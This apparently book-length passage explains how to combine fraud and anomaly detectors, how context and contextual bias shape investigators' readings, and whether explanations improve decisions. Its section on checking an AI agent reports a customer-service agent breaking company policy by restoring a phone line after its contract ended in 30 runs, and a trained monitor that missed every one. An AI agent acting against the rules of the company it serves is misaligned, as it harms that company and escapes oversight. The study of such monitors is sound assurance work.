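The detector in the 100,000-case example flags 80% of true cases and 2% of innocent ones, so its ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.02 = 40. The ratio multiplies the odds. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to 40 to 99, which is the 29% precision from the first section. A second flag multiplies them again:

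odds after both flags = base-rate odds × ratio of the first flag × ratio of the second flag among cases the first detector flagged

If the second detector has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it, it flags 640 (80%) of the 800 true cases the first one caught and about 40 (2%) of the 1,980 innocent cases the first one flagged. Precision among the cases that both flag is therefore 640 out of about 680, or 94%.

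Now suppose half of the first detector's false flags also trigger the second. The second detector still catches 640 of the 800 true cases, and its overall false-positive rate can still be 2%, because its other 990 false flags fall on different customers. But the joint flags now include 990 innocent customers, so precision is 640 out of 1,630, or 39%.

| First detector's false flags that also trigger the second | Innocent cases both flag | Ratio of the second flag | Precision of joint flags |
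|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 40 | 40 | 94% |
| 8% | 158 | 10 | 80% |
| 32% | 634 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 50% | 990 | 1.6 | 39% |
| 80% | 1,584 | 1 | 29% |

An overlap of only 8% makes one joint flag in five false. At 80%, the second flag adds no information, because it is as common among the first detector's false positives as among its correct flags. Both detectors have the same catch rate and the same false-positive rate in every row of the table, so a bank can't use two good test reports to work out which row it is in.

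"Independent" here means only that the two detectors' errors are unrelated. Two good detectors should still often agree, since both respond to real wrongdoing. In the first row they both flag 680 cases, while two detectors that each flagged 2.78% of customers at random would both flag only 77. A large overlap across all cases therefore doesn't show that the detectors share errors. To find shared errors, the bank has to count only the innocent cases that both flagged.

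### Why detectors make the same mistakes

Detectors that use the same data are affected by the same errors. If a fault in a bank's payment feed swaps incoming and outgoing transfers, as happened in Abolfadl's simulation, every detector that uses the feed will give wrong results for the same customers, even if their mathematics is very different.

Shared training labels have a similar effect. Two classifiers trained on the same past investigations also learn the investigators' mistakes. If those investigators tended to mistake students with foreign transfers for money mules, both models will probably flag the next such student.

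An innocent event can also be unusual in several ways at once. The house sale could set off both a rule and an anomaly detector, even if separate teams had built them from separate data. A freelancer with irregular income from foreign clients might set off most of a bank's detectors every few months. These shared errors are the hardest to remove because each detector measures correctly.

One detector's output can be an input to another. OCBC's money-mule classifier, for example, uses past suspicious transaction reports about a customer's contacts. If a rule's flag led to one of those reports, the classifier's higher score partly repeats the rule's result.

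### When detectors look for different things

A flagged case is less likely to be true if a second detector could have caught it but didn't flag it. In the example with independent errors, the second detector fails to flag 160 of the 800 true cases and about 1,940 of the 1,980 innocent ones. A case that only the first detector flagged therefore has a 7.6% chance of being true, compared with 29% before the second detector ran. Investigators could reasonably move such a case down the queue.

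The result is very different when the detectors target different kinds of cases. Suppose half of the 1,000 true cases are mule accounts and half are accounts that a thief has taken over. One detector flags 80% of the mule accounts but only 2% of the stolen accounts, the same rate as for innocent customers. The other does the reverse, and their errors are independent.

Each detector flags 410 true cases, with a precision of 17%. Together they flag 804 of the 1,000 true cases, but only 16 of those get both flags. A rule that required agreement would discard the other 788, even though the missing second flag lowers the chance that a case is true only from 17.2% to 16.9%.

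Majority rules among larger groups fail in the same way, because five specialists in five kinds of fraud would rarely produce three flags on one true case. Averaging scores has a related weakness, since several low scores can offset a high one. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert*, tested three simple detectors on records of web traffic and computer systems. The best of the three scored 53.2 out of 100 for finding the anomalous points, and an average of all three scored 43.1.

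Their own system has four language-model analysers, which look for isolated spikes, lasting shifts, changes in seasonal rhythm and changes in the shape of a pattern. A further model weighs the measurements behind each finding, so one clear shift can outweigh three analysers that found nothing. The system scored 66.3. Comparing it with the simple detectors doesn't isolate the benefit of weighing evidence over counting votes, because the analysers also used different tools.

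### Attacks that every method missed

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the drawbacks of a unanimity rule can be. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company under attack and gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts to five language-model approaches. Each approach searched the logs, then escalated or dismissed each alert. One made a few searches and decided, while others searched step by step, reviewed their own answers, or took a majority vote over three runs.

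All five approaches caught 32 of the 225 alerts from the attack, and all five missed 26. The table compares three ways to use their decisions, with counts derived from the published results.

| Escalate the alert if | Attack alerts escalated (of 225) | Benign alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| All five approaches would | 32 | 0 |
| The best single approach would | 134 | 1 |
| At least one approach would | 199 | 143 |

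Escalating only when all five methods agreed was always right, but it caught only 14% of the attack alerts. Escalating on any single vote caught 88%, and 58% of those escalations were correct. For a team that can handle 342 alerts, escalating on any single vote looks by far the best. Requiring all five to agree would make sense only if the team could review no more than a few dozen.

The majority vote over three runs missed 54.2% of the attack alerts. The best approach, which investigated each alert once and used less than a fifth as much text, missed 40.4%. Three runs of one model with the same instructions are a poor substitute for three different methods, because the runs tend to make the same mistakes.

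The approaches often failed in the same place, when a search returned nothing. When none of their searches returned a record, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. All five used the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same search tools, so they were likely to share a weakness.

The 26 shared misses were mostly avoidable. Tsegai and colleagues built another system with the same model and tools that requires stronger evidence before closing an alert, and it escalated 23 of the 26. The evidence was available, so the five approaches failed mostly because of how they worked. An investigator would have had good reason to trust five methods that all found nothing, but would have been wrong 26 times in 905.

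The new system can still produce false agreement. It divides the work among a model that investigates, one that challenges the conclusion and one that decides. In a second simulated attack, the investigating model searched for a web address and found only the original alert. All three models accepted that incomplete evidence, and the system missed the attack.

The exact rates may not hold for a real security team. Two kinds of scanning accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and GPT-4.1, released in 2025, is well behind current models.

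### Four checks on an AI agent's work

Shared training labels had a measurable effect in a study of AI customer-service agents. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) applied four checks to 456 recorded runs in which an agent helped a simulated telecom customer.

An outcome check compared the result with what the task required. A rule checker looked for breaches of 19 company rules. A support check tested whether the agent's own readings supported certain claims and purchases. A monitor, which was a classifier trained on the outcome check's verdicts, was meant to give early warning of failure.

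The expected figures below are the numbers of runs that both methods in a pair would flag if their flags were unrelated. For example, the monitor flagged 183 runs and the outcome check flagged 231, so their expected overlap is 183 × 231 ÷ 456, or about 93.

| Pair of checks | Runs both flagged | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and outcome check | 161 | 93 |
| Rule checker and outcome check | 178 | 171 |
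| Rule checker and support check | 102 | 87 |
| Rule checker and monitor | 131 | 136 |
| Support check and outcome check | 46 | 59 |
| Support check and monitor | 30 | 47 |

The monitor and the outcome check are the only two methods that agree far more often than expected. Because the monitor learned from the outcome check's verdicts, their agreement may not mean that both are good at finding real failures. Huang treats them as "one witness, not two" because they share labels.

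A second experiment supports this reading, because the labels largely determined what the monitor could find. In 30 runs, the agent broke company policy by restoring a phone line after reading that the line's contract had ended. The monitor caught none of these violations. After Huang retrained it on verdicts about that rule, it caught 22 but also raised 42 false alarms.

In 22 of the same 30 runs, the outcome check recorded a success and only the rule checker raised a flag. A majority rule that required two flags would have discarded those 22 runs, and nobody would have opened their logs. Anyone who read the log could have confirmed the breach from two entries, the contract's end date and the later restoration.

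In 49 runs, none of the four checks found anything. This doesn't show that the agent behaved properly, because none of them would flag a failure outside all four scopes.

The expected figures are reference points, not statistical tests, partly because the agent attempted each task four times and those runs resemble one another. The support check and the monitor are also simplified versions of published methods. No one independently established which runs were acceptable overall, so the study can't show how often a joint flag was right.

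### Consensus as a label

Some researchers use agreement to decide what counts as a true case. In *Unsupervised Consensus-Based Anomaly Detection for Spatiotemporal Malaria Incidence in Ghana*, Ansah-Narh and Asare Afrane (2026) ran four anomaly detectors on ten years of malaria admissions, with one record per region per month. They labelled a record an anomaly if at least three detectors flagged it, and normal otherwise.

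All four algorithms read the same nine inputs, although the paper describes them as independent because each uses different mathematics. Several of the inputs are nearly the same number: total cases, cases in young children, cases in everyone else, and the previous month's total.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

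A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Two of the detectors, Isolation Forest and Elliptic Envelope, had a kappa of 0.90. If each flags about a tenth of the months, as they were set to do, they share roughly 91% of their flags. In practice, they act much like one detector with two of the four votes, so a month they both flag needs only one more vote to be selected.

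Local Outlier Factor, by contrast, had a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.31 with the others. It compares each month with the 20 most similar months, so it can find a month that is odd among its neighbours but unremarkable in the country as a whole. The rule labels a month normal if only this detector flagged it. Those flags may have been mostly noise, but nobody can tell from the votes, because there is no separate record of which months deserved attention.

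The study cites a large difference in malaria cases between "anomalous" and "normal" months as support for its labels. This is very little evidence, because the detectors chose the months using those same case counts. The rule also labelled 46 of 120 months anomalous in Ashanti, the region with the most malaria. More than a third of a region's months can hardly be unusual for that region, which suggests that the detectors agreed partly because Ashanti has more cases than other regions.

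Ansah-Narh and Asare Afrane say that an anomaly is a reason to investigate, not proof of an outbreak. The label "normal" is riskier because it implies that health officials don't need to investigate that month.

### Consensus as a way to order the queue

*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026) used agreement more cautiously. The researchers compared 19 anomaly detectors on photographs of small metal parts for Los Alamos National Laboratory. The detectors learn from images of good parts, and the researchers suspected that some of the "good" images were doubtful. They ran each detector on its own training images and marked any image that at least six detectors flagged as a priority for expert review. They state that these marks do not change the images' labels.

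Szklarzewski and colleagues tested automatic removal by deleting every marked image and retraining the detectors. On one group of parts, the PatchCore detector's score rose from 0.50 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect. On another group, the CFlow detector's score fell from 0.72 to 0.31. Each score is a rough estimate because the test sets held only about 50 images each, but the mixed results led the researchers to recommend selective review over removing every marked image.

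A threshold of six detectors out of 19 suits the purpose because an unusual image can reach an expert even when most detectors don't flag it. If the six are all wrong, the expert loses a few minutes. When a consensus rule is used to label images directly, the mistake stays in the data, and a detector later trained on that data may learn it.

### What to show beside the flag

A count such as "4 of 7 methods flagged this" doesn't show whether all seven methods could judge the case. In *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026) ran seven image-manipulation detectors on a genuine photograph of three zebras. Four flagged it as fake, so a majority vote would have wrongly labelled it fake.

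Two of the four methods were designed to find altered human faces, and the picture contained none. The other two are designed to detect local edits, but they highlighted mostly different zebras, so they only weakly support any single edit. One of these two also scored barely above its threshold.

Li and colleagues gave each detector a "tool card", a short description of what it can detect, its threshold and how to interpret its score. Language models read the cards, examined the image and chose which detector results to use. The table gives results for 200 images, half of them genuine, from sources that the detectors had not been trained on.

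| How the results were combined | Genuine images cleared | Manipulated images caught |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed formula, with no cards or language model | 7% | 100% |
| One Gemma 4 model does everything, with cards | 37% | 96% |
| Separate models screen each detector and judge (GPT-4o) | 28% | 99% |
| The same arrangement with Gemma 4 | 47% | 95% |
| The same, with GPT-5 as the judge | 82% | 86% |

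The formula reported a manipulation whenever any detector passed its threshold, so it caught every manipulation but cleared almost no genuine images. Every version with a language model did better, but all of them also had the cards, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the cards. With the same cards and the same arrangement, the share of genuine images cleared ranged from 28% to 82% depending on which model read the cards. The study had no human judges, and an investigator might use the cards better than the models did or ignore them.

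Even the best version wrongly flagged 18% of the genuine images. If 1% of the images in a real queue were manipulated, fewer than one in 20 of that version's flags would be correct.

A card is still worth having, because it costs a few sentences per detector and would have removed two of the zebra flags immediately. For the student who collected money for a group holiday, the display could combine short cards with the results (the last two methods and all the figures are invented):

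| Method | Result | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| New-payer rule | Flagged | Many new payers and money that leaves quickly; doesn't cover the purpose of payments |
| Mule classifier | Flagged | Accounts that resemble past mule accounts, as earlier investigators labelled them |
| Anomaly detector | Flagged | Activity unusual for this customer or for students; no data on wrongdoing |
| Sanctions list match | Ran, no flag | Names on the list; doesn't cover mule activity |
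| Shared-device check | Could not run | Several accounts used from one phone; no login records for this customer |

All three flags are based on the same twelve payments. Of the last 150 accounts the rule flagged, 22 led to a report. The classifier also flagged 82 of the 150, including 18 of those 22 and 64 of the 128 that investigators cleared. All three methods flagged 75 of the 150, and 17 of those led to a report.

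From these counts, precision is 15% for the rule alone, 22% for the rule and the classifier, and 23% for all three, so the third flag adds almost nothing. With so few cases, even the rise from 15% to 23% could be chance, since 17 out of 75 is consistent with a true rate of roughly 15% to 33%. Without the counts, most people would probably think a case flagged by all three methods was strong.

The last two rows of the table need different wording because the sanctions check ran and found no match, while the device check never ran. The sanctions result is little evidence for or against mule activity, and the missing device check gives no reason to clear the student or to suspect her.

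To produce such counts, a bank has to record every detector's result on each case the rule flags, including results below the threshold. It also has to investigate some cases where the detectors disagree. If investigators open only the accounts that every detector flagged, the bank will never learn how often the detectors agree about innocent customers. For a sample of cases, investigators should also decide whether to file a report before they see how many detectors agreed, because the agreement might persuade them to file and so make the combination look more accurate than it is.

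## How context changes the meaning of a flag

A travel booking for twelve people explained the payments on the student's account. No detector had access to the booking, so more flags would not have revealed this explanation. Context consists of facts like this, which are not reflected in a detector's score but change what its flag implies.

| Kind of context | A fact that would change the flag |
|---|---|
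| The case's own history | The customer receives a bonus of this size every March |
| A fair comparison population | Most people in the same job do the same thing |
| Outside events | A factory closed, so hundreds of people claimed benefits in one week |
| Quality of the data | A clerk entered the amount in cents instead of dollars |
| Known innocent explanations | The customer sold a house |

### One record, three comparisons

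At 2 a.m. on 1 July, a staff account at a company with 6,000 employees copies 40,000 customer records to another server. The account belongs to one of the company's eight database administrators. (The case and its figures are invented.)

| Compared with | How common such a large copy was | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| All staff, that night | 5 of 6,000 | Extremely unusual |
| Database administrators, that night | 5 of 8 | Ordinary |
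| The same person, on the first night of the previous 12 months | 11 of 12 | Routine |

Suppose someone stealing data has a 10% chance of making such a copy on a given night, compared with about 0.08% for staff in general. The likelihood ratio is then about 120, so the copy is strong evidence of theft. But this administrator makes the copy on about 92% of such nights because it is the monthly backup, and a dishonest administrator would have to run the backup too. Since both chances are about 92%, the ratio is about 1 and the copy is not evidence either way.

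A person's history can also mislead, because someone who had stolen records every month for a year would look as routine as someone running monthly backups. The investigator still has to check the backup schedule and where the records went.

A company should choose its comparison groups before any case arises. Otherwise, an investigator can make almost anyone look odd or ordinary by choosing the group afterwards. In Angdembay's insider-threat audit, changing the comparison group also replaced many of the features that were supposed to explain misuse.

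### Taking the question back to the source

Statistical agencies routinely check suspicious values, usually without suspecting anyone of a crime. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron, 2021) describes how the European Central Bank (ECB) tested this kind of checking on the reports it collects from the banks it supervises.

The models learned how the figures in a bank's report depend on one another, then forecast each figure from the others. The software put the gaps between reported and forecast values on a common scale so that staff could compare figures of very different sizes and start with the largest gaps. It then converted the values back to their original units. Staff could tell a bank which figure had caught their attention and what range they considered plausible, then ask it to confirm the figure or look for an error.

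In a user study, ECB experts took a few selected cases to the banks. They found cases of misreporting, and the data were corrected. The paper doesn't give the number of cases or of queried values that were correct, so it shows the procedure can work but not how often.

Asking the bank is a good test because the bank can confirm the figure as easily as correct it. Naming the plausible range is riskier because it tells a dishonest bank which figures would seem plausible. An investigator who suspects fraud should probably first ask for the source of the figure, without revealing the range.

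The ECB team also wanted to be sure new checks did not fall mainly on one group, such as small banks. A large bank's normal range would be a poor standard for a small lender with a different business.

When many figures shift at once, experts have to work out whether an outside event caused the shift. The World Bank's *Anomaly Explanation Methodology Handbook* (2025) describes a procedure for this that uses language models to propose causes for odd values in development statistics. Before asking the model for an explanation, the software collects the surrounding years of data, the country, and the definition of the indicator, and notes whether any values are imputed (estimated by statisticians). For an odd GDP figure in 2019–2020, the model would receive the values from 2010 to 2024.

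The model must then assign a category, such as a data error, an external event, a change in measurement or insufficient data. It also gives its confidence, its evidence and how well documented that evidence is. A person reviews the answer next to a chart of the data and approves or rejects it. The handbook treats the model's answers as hypotheses and warns that models may describe events that never happened, have little information about the last year or two, and do worse on less-documented countries.

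It is sensible to supply the definition and the imputation status first, because either can end the inquiry before anyone looks for a dramatic cause. A plausible cause still needs to be confirmed. The pandemic could seem to explain almost any odd figure from 2020, including one that a clerk mistyped. A reviewer should look for other evidence that would be expected if the explanation were right, such as a similar fall in related figures.

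### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026).

OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to judge whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether the company should refer the account to the police. The company banned the account but did not refer it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". It told 1130 NewsRadio that a referral required signs of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

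OpenAI has since made the criteria more flexible to allow for a user who may pose an imminent risk but never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today.

The conversations in that account had not changed, but new criteria gave them a different meaning. The lack of a stated plan used to be a reason not to refer, but it can now be a gap in what the company knows.

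The new test seems closer to what a chat log can show. A person may own guns, or have worried a doctor or a teacher, without ever mentioning it to a chatbot. Local authorities are more likely to know. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a related point when it asked a US court to dismiss victims' lawsuits, arguing that the case involves British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. A referral is useful partly because it brings a flag to people who may have the missing context.

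*OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert the police. A fair judgement of whether the reviewers should have foreseen the attack depends on what they could see in June 2025 and how many other accounts looked similar, and neither is public.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the flagged posts described scenarios of gun violence and that employees were concerned (as cited in Lethbridge Herald, 2026). British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that OpenAI's leaders refused, but no court has tested these claims. According to Weichel, OpenAI declined to give the province the chats.

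Later reports are even harder to use. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) covers an alleged exchange about the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers alleged advice on weapon accessories in the months before the attack. The attacker had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the attacker's name. Reviewers of the first account in June could not have read anything written later.

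The number of similar accounts matters because of the base rate. Suppose 2,000 accounts a year contained comparable material and two of their owners later attacked somebody (both figures are invented). Referring every account would give the police 1,998 people who would not attack anyone, and referring none would miss both attackers. Reasonable people could disagree about which accounts to refer, and the answer depends partly on whether a referral leads to a quiet check of records or to armed officers at the door.

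A company that changes its referral criteria should also review old cases. O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months" before the letter, so the new criteria may have been in force before the attack. The letter does not mention a review of accounts banned under the old criteria. If a company recorded its reason each time it decided not to refer a case, it could search for every case closed for lack of imminent planning and reconsider those first.

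### When background misleads the examiner

Investigators should not necessarily see every available fact from the start, because irrelevant background can change how an examiner reads a piece of evidence. Forensic scientists call this contextual bias and have studied it for about twenty years.

Curley, Munro and colleagues, in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, describe two of the best-known experiments. In the first, researchers gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had judged a match in an earlier case, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Four of the five changed their decision.

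The second study used a DNA mixture from a real gang rape case. The original examiners, who knew that one of the attackers had testified against the suspect, concluded that they could not exclude him. When 17 other examiners saw the same data without that background, 12 excluded him, four called the result inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original finding.

Computer output can have a similar effect. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 members of the public a photograph of a robber and three faces that a search had supposedly found. All three belonged to people presumed innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned descriptions to the three men, saying that one had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time, and one had formerly served in the US Coast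 Guard.

Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51% chose the man with the criminal past. Another 26% chose the man who was supposedly in prison during the robbery, slightly more than the 23% who chose the Coast Guard veteran. Some participants may have noticed the word "prison" and missed that being there gave the man an alibi.

In the other task, participants thought a face looked more like the robber when it had a random similarity score of 98 rather than 84, but the scores did not affect whom they picked. They were not trained examiners, and most failed an attention check, so the exact percentages mean little for professionals.

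Background information also influences which evidence people collect. *Justice at Risk* cites a study in which crime-scene investigators secured traces differently depending on whether they had heard beforehand that the case was a suicide or a violent death. Likewise, an investigator who starts with the label "suspected fraudster" may request different records than one who starts with "unusual payment".

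### Why a more accurate examiner can make a court less accurate

Forensic scientists have a formal test for which background an examiner should use. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, sets it out for pattern evidence such as fingerprints. Let E be what the examiner observes, H the proposition that two prints have the same source, and A the proposition that they don't. A piece of context, CI, is relevant to the task if

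p(E | H, CI) ≠ p(E | H) or p(E | A, CI) ≠ p(E | A)

Context is relevant only if it changes how likely the observations would be under at least one of the two propositions. For example, a curved surface is relevant because it distorts a print, but a confession is not, because it doesn't change the ridges on a finger.

A confession makes it more likely that the suspect left the print, so an examiner who takes it into account may be right more often. But if a jury hears about the confession and the fingerprint match as two separate pieces of evidence, it counts the confession twice, because the confession helped to produce the match. This is known as the criminalist's paradox.

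Thompson used a model fitted to a large study of fingerprint examiners to estimate how much lowering the threshold for declaring a match weakens the match as evidence. At the examiners' usual threshold, a match had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation roughly halved that ratio, and lowering it by about one standard deviation reduced it to 39.

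In a simplified court that also hears an eyewitness, lowering the threshold by one standard deviation raised the conviction rate from 62% to 74% for guilty people and from 1.6% to 6.3% for innocent people. Lower thresholds gave the best overall results when 90% of suspects were guilty, even with a false conviction counted as ten times as bad as a false acquittal, but the highest threshold did best when only 10% were guilty. Most flagging systems are closer to the 10% case, because most of the people they flag have done nothing wrong.

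### Sequential unmasking and its critics

The main remedy is sequential unmasking, which *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed for DNA. The examiner interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. Later versions extend the idea to other kinds of expert judgement. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should see only relevant information, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting. If a later fact changes the expert's mind, the file shows the change.

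Practice often falls far short of this. According to *Biased and Biasing* (2025), over 40% of formal requests for forensic examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record.

Curley and colleagues doubt that the research justifies strong conclusions. The Madrid experiment had five participants and no control group, and other studies used statistical tests incorrectly or did not explain how they assigned people to groups. Some studies found no effect, including one on shoe prints. In another study, novices made 46 errors and experts made four. Curley and colleagues also argue that an examiner who knows nothing about a case may run the wrong tests.

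Thompson (2020) objects in *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that Curley et al. never properly define "task-relevant". This answers part of the criticism, since a fact needed to choose a test is relevant to that choice, and a colleague who doesn't interpret the result could make the choice. The early experiments were still small, but a 2019 review by Innocence Project researchers covered 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines, so the case for contextual bias no longer depends on five fingerprint experts.

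Delaying irrelevant information may not be enough to prevent bias. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) discuss their preregistered experiment, in which 308 lay people assessed an offender's risk of committing another crime. Irrelevant details biased the assessments by the same amount whether people read them before or after using a standard scoring tool. Critics replied that sequential unmasking requires leaving irrelevant facts out altogether, not showing them later. Oberlader and Verschuere answer that psychologists often have no agreed list of what is irrelevant. Investigators who review flagged cases often lack such a list too.

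### What to show first, later or never

An investigator has to interpret the record and then decide the whole case, whereas a fingerprint examiner answers one narrow question and leaves the rest to the court. A fact may therefore be irrelevant to interpreting the record but relevant to deciding the case. For the database administrator, the order could be as follows.

| When | What the investigator sees | Why |
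|---|---|---|
| First | The copied records and their destination, known data faults, the backup schedule, the comparison group fixed in advance | These determine whether the copy was unusual |
| After writing down a first reading | The exact score, other detectors' results, earlier flags and how they ended | These can affect the decision but may also colour the reading |
| Never, unless the case raises a specific question about it | Religion, health, unrelated convictions, a colleague's opinion of the person | These don't change what the copy shows |

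The detector's general track record can still appear at the start, because it isn't about this administrator. The list of records to request should also be final before the second stage, so that an earlier flag doesn't steer the search toward further incriminating material.

Innocent context can mislead investigators too. An investigator who reads that files were copied for a "monthly backup" might accept that convenient explanation and close the case without checking where the copy went. What the investigator reads first should include one fact that would be hard to reconcile with the innocent explanation, such as a copy sent to a server outside the company.

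A second reviewer should see the evidence before the first reviewer's conclusion, because a sign-off from someone who already knows that conclusion adds little. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) describes a European study of real firearms cases in which the second examiner sometimes knew the first one's result. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know it.

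If an earlier conviction for data theft influences the final decision, the investigator should record that separately from what the copy showed. The police probably already know about the conviction and could otherwise count it twice.

### The privacy cost

Gathering context means looking further into people's lives, and most of those people are innocent. If investigators in the first section's example opened a year of private messages for every flag, 71% of the people whose messages they read would have done nothing wrong. The facts that clear someone can be the most private, such as an illness, a divorce or money sent to a relative in trouble.

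Even a fair comparison can require sensitive data. Regular transfers abroad are unusual among all customers but ordinary among people with family overseas, and a bank can compare a customer with that group only if it knows who has family overseas. Sending the context to an outside company adds another risk. The World Bank advises against using its own method for highly sensitive data that cannot be sent to an outside provider's language model.

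OpenAI's looser criteria also threaten privacy, because the company will probably report more people to the police who were never going to hurt anyone. O'Leary acknowledges the conflict between privacy and safety but doesn't estimate how many more referrals to expect. Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* quotes Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, who said that the Tumbler Ridge case raises a separate issue of what duty to disclose such information organisations should have.

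A narrow question often makes a wide search unnecessary. Checking whether a backup was scheduled for this server at 2 a.m. could explain the copy without revealing anything about the administrator's private life. Before requesting anything more personal, the investigator should be able to name an answer that would change the disposition. Asking where the records were sent meets that standard, but asking for the administrator's bank balance does not, because debt might suggest a motive without making a scheduled backup a theft.

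## Whether explanations improve investigators' decisions

An investigator can find an explanation clear and convincing and still judge the flag no better than without it. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people flagged cases with known answers, add an explanation to some of them, and compare the decisions. The most useful baseline is usually the detector's score without an explanation, because a working system would normally show the score anyway.

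### The same three fraud analysts, tested twice

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with three professional analysts who review orders for a large online retailer. The retailer's system scores each order for fraud risk, accepts the safest, rejects the riskiest and sends the uncertain ones to the analysts. For the experiment, the researchers selected 1,300 past orders from the uncertain group so that half were fraudulent.

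The analysts first saw only the order data, then also the score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six inputs that contributed most to the score according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for decision trees.

| Display | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest orders declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 s |
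| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 s |

The analysts were less accurate when they saw the score than when they saw only the data. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, though none recovered all of it, and the gain over the score without an explanation was small enough to be due to chance.

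The 51% accuracy is surprisingly low, since guessing at random would have given 50%. This is probably because the sample was artificially made up of half fraudulent orders. With the score on the screen, the analysts approved more than three quarters of the orders. That would be sensible at work, where fraud is much rarer, but in this sample it led to many mistakes.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, used 500 orders per arm and let the analysts escalate a doubtful order to a senior colleague, as they would at work.

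The experiment also included two arms with placebo explanations, which look like real ones but contain nothing useful. One listed six of the model's inputs at random, and the other listed trivia, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or whether the amount contained a 4. If a placebo works as well as a real explanation, any benefit must come from having something extra on the screen, not from what it reveals about the detector.

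### Counting mistakes in money

Amarasinghe and colleagues judged the decisions mainly by a measure they call percent dollar regret, the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. With the weights they chose, it is

regret = [0.8 × value of honest orders declined + 3 × value of frauds approved] ÷ [4 × value of all honest orders]

The researchers used 4 because they expected an honest customer to spend another three times the order's value in later years. Declining an honest order has a 50% chance of losing that sale and a 10% chance of losing the later spending, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value, which covers the lost goods, the card companies' charges and the further fraud that lax checks attract.

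Suppose 100 orders of $100 each include 15 frauds, and an analyst declines ten honest orders and approves eight frauds. At $80 for each honest order declined and $300 for each fraud approved, the loss is $3,200 out of a possible $34,000, or 9.4%. An analyst who approved everything would lose 13.2% but be right 85% of the time, which is more accurate than the real analysts were in any arm.

| Display | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest orders declined | Average time |
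|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 58 s |
| With random explanations | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant explanations | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62 s |

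None of the differences in lost revenue was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations cost the retailer money. There was also no sign of a gain, and random explanations did about as well as real ones. The researchers tried other weights, such as counting an approved fraud at one to six times its value, and still found no significant difference.

The score alone raised accuracy and reduced the share of orders that analysts escalated from 5.9% to 2.2%. The average time per order fell by 28 seconds, but about 22 of those seconds come from how the researchers counted. They added ten minutes to each escalated order for the senior colleague's work, so fewer escalations automatically lowered the average. They also treated every escalated order as correctly decided.

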